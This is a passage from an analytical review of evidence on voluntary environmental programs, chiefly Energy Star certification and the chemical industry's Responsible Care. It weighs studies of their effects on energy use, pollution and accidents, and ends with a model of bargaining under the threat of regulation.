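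To estimate the label's net effect on energy use, researchers have to predict what manufacturers would sell without it. Houde (2018), in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, simulated this for refrigerators. Without the label, more models in the simulation only just met the federal minimum, but a small share were far more efficient than Energy Star required. The second change outweighed the first, so the refrigerators on offer were more efficient overall.

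This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Houde found that the label could benefit society if energy was cheap or the threshold was very strict. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde 2013), an earlier draft, used a similar model for the same market and concluded that Energy Star performed "surprisingly well" in terms of economic efficiency. The simulations measured different things, and the clustering is better supported than either the simulated loss or the simulated benefit.

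### Fake products and third-party testing

A label cannot save energy if the products carrying it do not meet the threshold. Until 2011, manufacturers mostly certified their own products. To test this system for *Energy Star Program* (2010), GAO investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones, and submitted 20 fictitious products.

The program approved 15 of the products, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a gasoline-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator, which its makers described as "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet." EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description, because an automated system had found the energy figures plausible. Another approved product was an air cleaner, which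 its manufacturer's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. The two products that officials rejected, a light bulb and a ventilating fan, were both in this group, because officials checked whether the required outside testing had taken place. The air cleaner also needed outside verification, but officials accepted an emailed statement that it met the standard.

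GAO's investigation showed that a dishonest company could easily get the label, but not how many real companies had obtained it dishonestly. The fake products met the threshold on paper, and GAO did not examine EPA's tests of products already on sale. The Inspector General's laboratory tests, completed the year before, had found that 98 percent of labeled units complied, although the tests covered only three types of product.

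In December 2009, before GAO published its findings, EPA had announced plans for independent testing. Under the new system, a recognized laboratory tests each model and an independent body certifies the results before the manufacturer can use the label. Certification bodies also test models already on the market. EPA originally planned for them to test at least 10 percent of certified basic models, according to *ENERGY STAR Testing and Verification*.

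In 2023 these bodies tested 1,218 models, and EPA reported a compliance rate of 94 percent in *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). EPA disqualified 74 models, 45 of them lighting products, although lighting made up about a ninth of the models tested. Some of the 74 may have failed tests in earlier years.

EPA disqualified three of the 161 audio and video products, displays and imaging devices that it tested in 2023, a compliance rate of about 98 percent. The Inspector General found the same rate for similar products when manufacturers certified their own, so these figures provide little evidence that third-party certification improved the performance of ordinary products. The comparison is rough, since the products and thresholds had changed. Companies might also have started to cheat if EPA had kept the old system after the GAO investigation.

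Light bulbs are the most plausible case of improvement. From 2013, EPA required extra tests and quality controls from companies that sold compact fluorescent bulbs made by suppliers with high failure rates. According to ENERGY STAR's website, the disqualification rate for these bulbs then "decreased meaningfully." Closer checking may have led suppliers to make better bulbs, but the rate could also have fallen because weak suppliers left a shrinking market.

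Cheating is probably a smaller problem for EPA's savings estimate than purchases that would have happened anyway. If 6 percent of labeled products saved nothing but sold as well as the others, the estimate would be 6 percent too high. In the invented refrigerator market, the simple calculation was five times too high even though every labeled product met the threshold.

### Products, buildings and plants

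Studies of refrigerators show that the label changed how manufacturers designed them and which models some people bought. It probably saved some energy when it led people who would otherwise have ignored energy use to choose a more efficient model. The net saving could be small, or even negative, if the label discouraged manufacturers from building even more efficient models. These studies are a weak guide to products such as printers, whose buyers have less information about running costs.

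Labeled buildings use less energy than most similar buildings by definition, but this does not mean the label made them efficient. An owner whose building already scores above the required 75 can get the label without improving anything, while one whose building scores 40 may not try. Participation also depends on income, which Kok and colleagues (cited by Houde) found to be one of the main demographic factors explaining the adoption of certified buildings. To measure the label's effect, researchers would have to compare changes in energy use at labeled and unlabeled buildings that were equally efficient before any of their owners sought the label.

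For commercial buildings, EPA's contractor estimated the sector's total efficiency gains, subtracted savings from state and utility programs, and credited the remainder to Energy Star. This method used no data from Energy Star and did not make the kind of comparison described above. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the contractor put the state and utility savings at 38.5 billion kWh but subtracted only 16.4 billion, because utilities' claims could not be taken at face value. The other 22 billion kWh stayed in the amount credited to Energy Star.

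The formula also did not separately subtract savings from the Department of Energy's work on efficient buildings and equipment. EPA staff said that an economic index in the formula accounted for that work. EPA defended the overall estimate as rigorous but agreed to an outside review. Still, the formula credited Energy Star with any savings that other programs did not explain, so it cannot show that the label caused them.

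The most relevant evidence for industrial plants comes from Pizer and colleagues, who found that Climate Wise had little or no effect on energy spending. Their data end in 2001, so they provide little evidence about the plant label that EPA introduced later. That label raises the same selection problem as the building label.

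## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner or safer?

During Responsible Care's first decade, a typical member-owned plant probably did not cut its toxic pollution faster than similar plants owned by other chemical companies. The program may have reduced serious accidents among members, but the evidence is weak. Researchers have found no clear further improvement since the association began requiring outside audits.

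### Pollution at members' plants

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used the TRI to follow 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms belonged to the Chemical Manufacturers' Association in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but the members owned about a third of the plants.

Chemical plants are hard to compare because they differ in size and in what they make. King and Lenox first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that a company must report to the government. For arsenic this is one pound and for isopropyl alcohol 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release, separately for each line of business and each year. Each plant's score compares its actual releases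 with this prediction:

relative emissions = (actual releases − predicted releases) ÷ typical size of such differences

A positive score means a plant is dirtier than others of its size and type. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' between 1990 and 1996. The difference was 0.045 a year, after controlling for the firm's current score, size and lines of business. This was statistically significant but small compared with the typical year-to-year change in a firm's score, about 0.4. When King and Lenox added a fixed effect for each firm, the estimate remained negative but was no longer significant. That second estimate provides little evidence about the program, because it is based only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

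King and Lenox also compared total toxicity-weighted releases before and after the program began. Until 1990, members and non-members cut their releases at similar rates. After that, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by turning activists' attention to the firms outside it. But publicity about the TRI alone could have led non-members to cut their releases faster.

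The measure of relative emissions depends on employee numbers, which King and Lenox had only for 1996. They estimated most earlier numbers from the production figures that plants reported to the TRI. Those figures are unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have reported their releases more carefully than other plants did, or employed fewer workers for the same output. Either would make members look dirtier than they were.

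### Did the code attract polluters?

Firms were more likely to belong to the association if they were large, specialized in chemicals or had a well-known name. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students in New York which companies they recognized. Members also tended to be dirtier than other firms of their size and type, and to operate in dirtier parts of the industry.

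King and Lenox explain this pattern by adverse selection, meaning that a program attracts the firms that benefit it least. A heavy polluter gains from a code that outsiders trust. After an accident, for example, it can argue in court that it followed accepted industry practice. If the association cannot tell which members are keeping their promises, or will not punish those that aren't, the polluter gets this protection without improving. Existing members then also have less reason to make an effort, which economists call moral hazard.

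The association could expel members, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had not expelled anyone for ignoring the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law discourages an association from fining its members. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, adds that a firm can avoid any penalty by leaving and that an association needs members to survive.

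King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute could rely on a government agency to impose penalties it could not impose itself. The institute also had fewer members, which competed less with one another, so the threat of punishment may not be the only reason the nuclear program has a better reputation.

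Most members of the chemical association belonged before Responsible Care took effect, so they cannot have joined to take advantage of it. In the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data for 1988 to 2001, 89 percent of the yearly records for members' plants came from companies that were already in the association in 1988 and 1989. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were dirtier than those that stayed out, but so were the firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations. The evidence is therefore stronger that the association kept heavy polluters than that the code attracted them.

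### A study that corrected for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by an average of 15.9 percent, compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of this size would offset nearly four years of that decline.

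They used two sets of instrumental variables to separate the program's effect from differences between the firms. For companies with several plants, they used the characteristics of the company's other plants. Suppose regulators in New Jersey make a company clean up its plant there. Meeting the code now costs the company less, so it is more likely to be a member, and membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. If New Jersey's demands have no direct effect in Louisiana, any resulting change at the Louisiana plant should come from the program.

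This reasoning fails if the company uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant. But the estimated effect of Responsible Care would then include a reduction that the program did not cause, so this error cannot explain the estimated increase.

The instruments for the full sample were the share of plants in the same line of business that belonged to members, and whether the firm had been in the association before Responsible Care. The second is doubtful because firms that had long belonged to the association may have had older processes that were harder to clean up. Prior membership is also nearly the same as membership in the program, since most members had it and only 5 percent of the records for other plants did, so using it as an instrument removes little of the original difference between the two groups.

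The estimate also changed between versions of the study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and estimated that Responsible Care raised pollution per employee by about 5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2 percent cut to a 12 percent increase, so the effect could have been zero. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger interpreted the interval as ruling out a cut larger than 2 percent. But their equation gives the previous year's pollution a weight of about 0.9, so a 2 percent cut in the first year could grow to about 18 percent at a plant that stayed in the program for many years, and an increase would grow in the same way.

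Simple averages favor the program. Between 1990 and 2000, average toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants and by 2.6 percent a year at others. Over ten years, that would be a drop of about 70 percent for members and a little over 20 percent for non-members. But these averages, unlike the regressions, are dominated by a few extremely polluting plants.

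Some of the dirtiest plants may have responded better to the program than the rest. In the earlier version, the estimated effect was more favorable for plants that had previously polluted more, although Responsible Care clearly reduced pollution in only about 1 percent of the records for member plants. Zhang and Khanna found a similar contrast between heavy and light polluters in 33/50. An average increase of 15.9 percent per plant therefore does not mean that members' total pollution was 15.9 percent higher than it would have been without the program.

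Responsible Care could have raised pollution if inspectors relaxed their supervision of members, as Innes and Sam estimate they did for 33/50, or if managers treated membership as a substitute for improvement. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did not test either explanation. Like King and Lenox, they found that the program did not lead the typical plant to cut its pollution faster, but the evidence that it made pollution worse is weaker.

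### Accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favorable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. Companies had to report such accidents to the federal workplace safety agency.

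Members' plants had 1.59 serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but members ran larger and more hazardous operations. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran controlled for each plant's size, pollution, unionization and past safety inspections, and used an instrumental variable to account for differences they could not observe. They then estimated how many accidents members' plants would have had without the program.

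| Accidents per 100 members' plants a year | With Responsible Care | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.32 | 4.31 | −2.99 |
| Accidents involving process safety or violations related to the codes | 0.95 | 6.70 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.60 |

According to these estimates, the program prevented 69 percent of serious accidents at members' plants. The first two differences are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent, and the third is not significant.

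The estimates also contradict one another. The accidents in the second row are a subset of the serious accidents in the first, yet the model predicts that without the program, members would have had 6.70 accidents of the narrower kind and only 4.31 serious accidents in total. This makes the 69 percent reduction hard to take literally.

When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. The actual rate was 1.59, so that would mean the program prevented about 30 percent of the serious accidents that would otherwise have happened.

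In their main analysis, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants as an instrument for membership in Responsible Care. The Clean Air Act already required companies to control these pollutants, so a firm with a high share could meet the program's pollution code at little extra cost and was more likely to be a member. They argue that this share should not affect accidents, because burning or absorbing fumes before they leave a plant does not stop a tank from exploding. The argument is reasonable, but plants that handle hazardous air pollutants may also run more dangerous processes or have managers who are more used to strict rules, and the control variables may not fully account for these differences.

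They valued the avoided accidents at $180 million to $800 million a year. This is probably too high even if their accident estimates are right, because they multiplied the reduction by 1,037 plants, the number that belonged to members at some point. Their data contain only about 570 members' plants in an average year.

### Why might accidents fall when pollution did not?

Accidents cost chemical companies far more than routine pollution does. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, all of which killed or injured someone. Over the five days following each accident, the company responsible lost an average of 1 percent of its market value, adjusted for overall stock market movements. When an employee died, it lost a further 2.6 percent. Most toxic releases, by contrast, are legal and do not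 damage the plant or expose the owner to large claims.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that it may be cheaper to improve safety than to cut pollution, because managers can prevent some accidents by giving safety more attention, while a large cut in pollution usually requires new equipment. Responsible Care drew managers' attention to safety. Chief executives had to sign an annual report on their company's performance, and the heads of leading firms pressured laggards at regional meetings. Plants also had to audit their own safety.

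However, a company that loses so much from accidents has good reason to prevent them whether or not it belongs to a program. Morgenstern and colleagues made the same point about energy savings to explain why Climate Wise achieved so little. Responsible Care could have made a large difference only if managers had been neglecting precautions that were in their company's interest. That is possible, since accident investigators have often blamed senior managers for inattention to safety, but nobody has tested whether it explains the results.

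Differences in method may also explain some of the contrast. The accident study relied on a single instrument and a different kind of model, and its main estimate is much larger than the matching estimate. The true effects on pollution and accidents could be closer together than the published figures are.

### The damage that one firm's accident does to others

Accidents also hurt companies that had nothing to do with them. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people in the industry's own polls did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Barnett and King call this a shared reputation, which any company in the industry can damage but cannot repair alone.

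Researchers measured how accidents affected the share prices of other firms with chemical operations, 735 in all. Before the Bhopal disaster, an average accident reduced the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care in 1989, the loss was about 1.1 percent, and afterward it was negligible.

This shared damage helps explain why the association cared about safety at every member's plants, but it gives each company little reason to prevent accidents, because the company does not pay for its competitors' losses.

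Barnett and King measured how investors reacted to accidents, not how often accidents happened, so their results may not reflect safer plants. They argue that Responsible Care made outsiders less alarmed by requiring companies to open their plants to visitors and explain the risks, and by coordinating the industry's response to emergencies. In support, they found that the damage to other firms fell mainly when the accident happened at a member's plant. The program protected members and non-members equally, so companies could benefit without joining.

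If this is correct, Responsible Care could have protected the industry's reputation without reducing pollution or accidents. It might even have weakened the pressure to prevent accidents, because each one did less harm to the industry. But Barnett and King did not measure how much companies communicated with the public, so they cannot confirm that openness was the reason.

The timing is also uncertain evidence. Only about 4 percent of the study's observations come from before Bhopal, so the 0.3 percent figure rests on very few accidents. The later decline could reflect anything that changed in the 1990s, including fading memories of Bhopal. The study tested for a gradual fading and found no significant sign of it. Still, its 30,751 observations are less informative than the same number of independent ones would be, because they come from only 92 accidents and chemical companies' shares tend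 to move together on any given day.

### What outside audits changed

In 2002 the association announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. The system started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. They must renew the certificate every three years. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants to check that it has a system for setting environmental and safety goals and tracking its progress. They do not check whether emissions are below a particular level.

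In the published version, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification began with the change at other chemical plants, using instrumental variables to correct for which firms were members. They found no statistically discernible average effect, and the result held in several versions of the model.

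*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms over the same years. It found no significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were.

These studies measure only what certification added to Responsible Care. If the program had already reduced accidents in the 1990s, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran believe, certification might have had less left to improve. According to Vidovic and colleagues, laws also covered 75 percent of the program's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things.

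The studies could also have missed a real effect, because serious accidents are so rare that even a large reduction is hard to detect. Li and colleagues had 10,315 yearly records, which would include only about 130 accidents if accidents were as frequent as in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data.

The 2013 draft of the emissions study treats every member's plant as certified from 2005, although companies had almost three years to complete their first audits. Some may also have started to prepare in 2002, which would have lowered their emissions in years the study counts as before certification. Both timing errors would make the estimated effect smaller.

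The draft's controls may also hide part of the effect. They include the parent firm's total toxic releases and the plant's share of that total. Multiplying the two gives the plant's own releases, so if certification reduced those releases, the controls could account for the reduction in the model instead of certification.

The audits may have done little because they checked management systems, not pollution. They could stop a company from claiming to have a system it lacked, which was one of the weaknesses King and Lenox had identified. But a company could pass an audit without making expensive cuts in its emissions.

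### The association's own figures

The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, takes a more positive view of Responsible Care. *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*, from the trade publication 3E, says that more than 150 companies took part in 2023 and credits the program with reducing certain emissions and the rates of employee injury and illness.

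Figures like these can show whether members are improving, which is useful to their workers and neighbors. But they do not include companies outside the program, so they cannot show that Responsible Care is the reason. The averages can also change when companies join or leave the association, and a decrease in certain emissions does not show whether others also fell.

Emissions fell across the chemical industry between 1987 and 2010, so the association could have reported a large reduction by its members even if Responsible Care had achieved nothing. Toxicity-weighted releases from the whole industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and King and Lenox found that members were improving no faster than non-members. Vidovic and colleagues found that emissions also fell in both groups between the mid-1990s and 2010.

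## What separated the programs that worked from those that did not?

Researchers have not found one feature that reliably explains success. Strict rules and outside checks probably help, but they also discourage firms from joining. Large financial rewards brought in nearly every eligible firm in some European programs, though each firm improved by only a few percent. The threat of a binding rule seems to influence both members and non-members, so it is a poor explanation for differences in their performance.

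### Pooling earlier studies

A 2008 meta-analysis by Darnall and Sides combined the results of nine studies from 1999 to 2007, covering more than 30,000 firms. According to EPOnline's *Study*, a news report on the paper, non-members performed 7.7 percent better than members. In programs whose members monitored themselves, non-members did 24 percent better. Darnall blames free riding where nobody outside the company checks its performance, and adds that non-members may have set themselves tougher goals than the programs did.

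In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programs. They found that a program's governance quality, meaning the rigor of its internal rules and procedures, predicts both the environmental and financial performance of its members.

The two analyses are compatible, because strict programs can help even when the average across strict and lax programs is poor. But pooling studies reduces only random error, not errors the studies share. If firms join programs to distract attention from rising pollution, every study that does not account for this will make membership look harmful, and averaging those studies will not correct the error. The nine studies also measured different things. Darnall and Sides counted recycling and time spent out of compliance with the law as environmental performance, so "7.7 percent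 better" does not mean 7.7 percent less pollution.

Many of the studies available to pool may also be weak. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification*, a review of labels for sustainably produced goods, identified 37 relevant studies, but only 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Six of those 14 found benefits.

Flankova and colleagues' test is also limited because it compares only 23 programs, however many studies it includes, and those programs differ in many ways besides their rules. Firms that accept strict rules may also be more committed to improving, which could explain part of the result. The test therefore cannot show that a lax program would do better if it tightened its rules. Responsible Care tightened its rules by requiring outside audits, and researchers found no clear improvement afterward.

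### What larger rewards achieved

Case studies show more clearly how programs differ. Morgenstern and Pizer edited a book of case studies on seven programs in the United States, Europe and Japan, which they summarize in Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* The estimated effects ranged from zero to 28 percent. The highest estimate was for 33/50, and later studies suggest it is too high. The energy and climate programs all had effects below 10 percent, typically around 5 percent.

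Denmark offered one of the largest rewards. From 1996 it taxed companies' carbon dioxide emissions but refunded nearly all of the tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an agreement. The firms had to complete an energy audit and make every improvement that would pay for itself quickly enough. Those that failed had to repay the refund. Studies estimated that the agreements cut energy use or emissions by 2 to 8 percent, although the higher figure came from a small number of firms.

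German industry's 1995 climate pledge initially came with neither a reward nor a threat. The cement industry, the only one with enough historical data to evaluate, improved its fuel efficiency about as fast under the pledge as it had over the previous two decades.

Incentives made more difference to the number of participants. Britain combined its climate agreements with an energy tax and emissions trading, and the agreements covered about 12,000 sites, nearly all that were eligible. Those sites produced almost 44 percent of British industrial emissions. A 5 percent cut at those sites would therefore lower total industrial emissions by 2.2 percent. The same cut in a program covering 10 percent of emissions would lower the total by only 0.5 percent.

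### The threat of a new rule

Metal finishers, which plate and coat metal parts, are mostly small firms with a single plant. EPA proposed new limits on their wastewater in 1995 and stricter ones in 2001. At the end of 1997, EPA and the industry's trade associations launched the Strategic Goals Program. Members promised to meet seven goals by 2002, such as halving their water use and cutting releases of organic chemicals by 90 percent from 1992 levels. They received free environmental audits, technical advice and interns to help with the paperwork.

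*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compared 65 members' plants with 134 others. Between 1995 and 2003, average air emissions fell by 7 percent at members' plants and by 56 percent at the others. However, members had started much cleaner, and a few large polluters dominated the non-members' average. After controlling for such differences, the study found no significant effect of membership over the whole period.

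Results for shorter periods were different. Members made less progress than non-members until about 2000 and more afterward, when the threat of regulation was greater. Perhaps they worked harder once they had to convince EPA that the program made a rule unnecessary. But the estimates are too large to take literally. For total air emissions, they imply that joining raised a plant's emissions almost sevenfold in the first period and cut them by about 95 percent in the second.

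The evidence that the threat of regulation itself reduced emissions is more consistent, but it depends on an awkward measure, the share of each plant's emissions that came from chemicals covered by the proposed rule. Brouhle and colleagues found that plants where this share fell also cut their total emissions more, whether or not they had joined the program.

Part of that relationship is arithmetic. Suppose a plant emits 500 pounds of covered chemicals and 500 pounds of others, then halves its covered emissions for reasons unrelated to the rule. Its total falls from 1,000 pounds to 750, and the covered share falls from 50 percent to 33. The plant would seem to have responded to the threat even though it had not. The results suggest that plants made many of their cuts in the chemicals EPA wanted to regulate, but the results do not establish why.

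There is also some evidence that the threat encouraged plants to join. In the smaller of the study's two samples, a plant that emitted only covered chemicals was about 20 percentage points more likely to join than one that emitted none of them. Membership in the trade association had a larger effect, about 35 points in the same sample, probably because the association had helped create the program and urged its members to take part.

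In 2003 EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule. The industry's association called this "the achievement of a generation," according to the earlier version of the study by Brouhle and colleagues. EPA cited cost, rather than the program's success, as its reason. Its analysis had found that the rule would close half of the industry's job shops, which finish parts for other companies.

### An invitation from the regulator

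Researchers can use Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative to separate the effect of joining a program from the effect of a regulator's attention. In 2007 the state invited 100 large emitters, of which 44 joined, along with nine plants it had not invited. Each member chose its own five-year goal. The state publicized members' successes and offered technical visits, promising not to share the findings with inspectors.

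In the 2016 version of their study, Griffiths and colleagues matched 48 members with similar non-members. They estimated that invited plants that did not join cut their annual air emissions by about 708,000 pounds more than plants that were neither invited nor members. Their figures imply that, among invited plants, joining was associated with a further cut of about 182,000 pounds. They suggest that companies may have taken the invitation as a warning that the state was watching them.

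A simpler explanation is that Ohio invited these plants because they were large polluters. If every plant had halved its emissions, one that started at a million pounds would have cut ten times as many pounds as one that started at 100,000. When Griffiths and colleagues measured proportional changes, invited plants did no better than the rest. They propose that invited non-members may have concentrated on pounds rather than percentages, but if two plants start with the same emissions, the one that cuts more pounds also cuts a larger percentage.

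The researchers considered comparing plants just inside the top 100 with plants just outside it, which would have largely removed the difference in size, but decided they had too few plants near the cutoff. One version would have included only 61 plants, and Ohio had invited 25 of them. The state also seems to have used criteria other than the published ranking.

Members cut pollutants covered by the Clean Air Act more than non-members did, both in pounds and proportionally, although the proportional result was statistically weaker. This could mean that a voluntary program works best alongside existing regulation. However, the estimate comes from only the seven members in the sample that had joined without an invitation. The Ohio results are weak evidence that official attention influences companies, although it may well do so.

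### Strict entry requirements

If strict programs get better results, an agency might want to admit only firms that meet high standards and reward them well. EPA tried this in 2000 with the National Environmental Performance Track. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash 2008) compares it with 33/50 and Project XL, in which EPA negotiated exemptions from existing rules.

| | 33/50 | Performance Track | Project XL |
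|---|---|---|---|
| To join | Short letter promising any cut in one of the chemicals | 22-page application, independently assessed management system, good compliance record, four new commitments | Detailed proposal and negotiated agreement |
| Main reward | Certificate and publicity | Publicity, low priority for routine inspections, minor relief from rules | Exemptions designed for each participant |
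| Participation | 1,294 companies | 548 facilities in October 2008 | Just over 50 agreements |

The programs that offered the most had the fewest members. Coglianese and Nash attribute this to the political risk of relaxing rules for selected companies. When EPA proposed more regulatory relief for Performance Track members, environmental groups objected that the program did not ensure superior performance. An agency can defend generous rewards only by demanding more from applicants, and many firms then decide that joining is not worth the effort.

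Performance Track members had to submit annual reports and reapply every three years. But EPA estimated that two of the main benefits, less frequent reporting on air pollutants and permission to store hazardous waste for longer, would save the average facility about $1,350 a year. Project XL offered more valuable exemptions, but a study of 11 early projects found that a proposal cost companies about $350,000 on average.

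Three programs are too few to prove the explanation. EPA also recruited heavily for 33/50, and the table counts companies for one program and facilities for another. The British and Danish agreements suggest that large rewards can attract many firms when the firms can manage the conditions attached.

Strict entry requirements did not guarantee good results either. EPA reported that Performance Track members saved 3.7 billion gallons of water between 2000 and 2006, but this figure does not show how much they would have saved without the program. EPA's Inspector General found in 2007 that some members had more violations and higher toxic releases than their industry's average. Coglianese and Nash reported that many members had not met their commitments. About half of the members held no major environmental permit, so the program probably admitted many plants with little pollution to cut.

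Even if stricter rules do improve the average member, they may reduce a program's total effect by keeping most firms out.

### Help from state governments

Many state pollution-prevention programs offered technical advice, seminars, grants or awards to help companies create less waste. Some states also charged companies fees for filing Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) reports, or penalized those that failed to report, so these programs were not entirely voluntary.

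Bui and Kapon followed nearly 6,500 manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2003. They used differences in when states adopted their programs to estimate that a state program reduced annual toxic releases at the average plant by 11 to 15 percent. Every $100,000 of federal matching money for a state's program was associated with a further reduction of 1 to 1.5 percent.

Bui and Kapon's estimate depends on which states adopted programs and when, not on a comparison of plants that sought help with plants that did not. It therefore avoids the bias that affects most studies of voluntary programs because companies choose whether to join. But a state that adopted a program because its voters cared more about pollution might also have enforced other laws more strictly. There is also little or no data from before the start of the 27 state programs that began before 1990.

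Technical assistance reduced releases only of chemicals that conventional regulation did not already cover, perhaps because companies had already looked for ways to control the regulated ones. This is evidence that voluntary programs can work without a binding rule behind them, although the plants still had to report their releases publicly. Fees and penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, which suggests that monitoring matters when a program relies on pressure.

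Advice appears to have spread within industries. A plant's releases fell more when programs in other states offered advice or training to a larger share of the plants in its industry.

### Are these programs more than a modest supplement?

Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programs can be at most "a modest supplement to government regulation." In their view, few firms join, the gains are small, and programs work best when the government checks members' claims and could impose a binding rule. Performance Track had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of potential members. The gains can be small even with outside certification. In one of the most sophisticated studies of ISO 14001, a private standard for environmental management, certified facilities were out of compliance with the law for only a week less, on average, than other facilities.

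Their claim about regulatory threats is weaker than their claim about size. They note that EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the 33/50 chemicals before that program began, and that firms cut those chemicals faster in states with strong environmental groups. But a voluntary program could appear successful when the threat of regulation caused the reductions.

Defenders of voluntary programs can argue that most evaluations leave out important benefits, including low cost. EPA's budget for compliance and enforcement was more than $790 million in 2015, while the 53 smaller voluntary programs surveyed in 2006 had shared about $143 million. Even a small reduction in pollution may be worth having if it costs little enough, but whether a program is good value depends on how much pollution each dollar prevents, not on the size of its budget.

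Voluntary programs may also help regulators learn. Darnall, whose meta-analysis found that members did worse than non-members, points out that programs can test new policy ideas before regulators apply them to everyone. Comparing members' pollution with non-members' would not measure this benefit. But it is a benefit only if regulators later use what they learn, and the studies described above did not test whether they did.

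The reply is strongest on non-members. Coglianese and Nash set aside effects on non-members as weak at best, but Bui and Kapon found that information from state programs spread widely within industries. Bui and Kapon's estimated reduction of 11 to 15 percent also covers plants whether or not they sought help. Across a whole state, that reduction could amount to more than a larger percentage cut among the few firms that join a typical program.

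Voluntary programs are therefore more useful than Coglianese and Nash acknowledge, but they are not a good substitute for binding rules when a large cut in pollution is needed. In the 33/50 program, releases of the two chemicals that a treaty was phasing out fell far more than releases of the other 15.

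## Why might a voluntary program delay a binding rule, replace it or prepare for it?

A voluntary program that cuts its members' pollution by a few percent could do more harm than good if it delays or replaces a rule that would have cut everyone's pollution by half. It could also help more than its own results suggest if it makes such a rule easier to write or cheaper to meet.

### Bargaining under a threat

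The standard model of voluntary agreements comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A company accepts a voluntary target if meeting it costs no more than the company would expect to pay without an agreement:

cost of the voluntary target ≤ probability of a rule × cost of the rule

Suppose legislators are considering a rule that would make a company cut its pollution by 100 tons a year. Cutting q tons costs $100 × q², so each ton costs more than the one before, and the rule would cost the company $1 million. If the rule has a 25 percent chance of passing, refusing a voluntary agreement that would replace it has an expected cost of $250,000. Cutting 50 tons would cost the same amount, so the company will accept any target up to 50 tons.

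The regulator also has a minimum. Suppose each ton avoided is worth $20,000 to the public, and the regulator cares about this benefit minus the company's costs.

| Chance of the rule | Company's expected cost | Average cut from waiting for the rule | Least the regulator will accept | Most the company will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | $640,000 | 64 tons | 40 tons | 80 tons |
| 25% | $250,000 | 25 tons | 13 tons | 50 tons |
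| 4% | $40,000 | 4 tons | 2 tons | 20 tons |

A weaker threat therefore leads to a weaker target. Whether the agreement achieves more than waiting would depends on how well each side bargains. If the rule has a 25 percent chance of passing, a determined regulator could get a cut of 50 tons, twice the average cut from waiting. A less determined one might settle for 13, because the first tons cost so little to cut that a certain cut of 13 brings the same net benefit as a one-in-four chance of cutting 100. If the regulator also had to spend money to get the rule passed, it would settle for even less.

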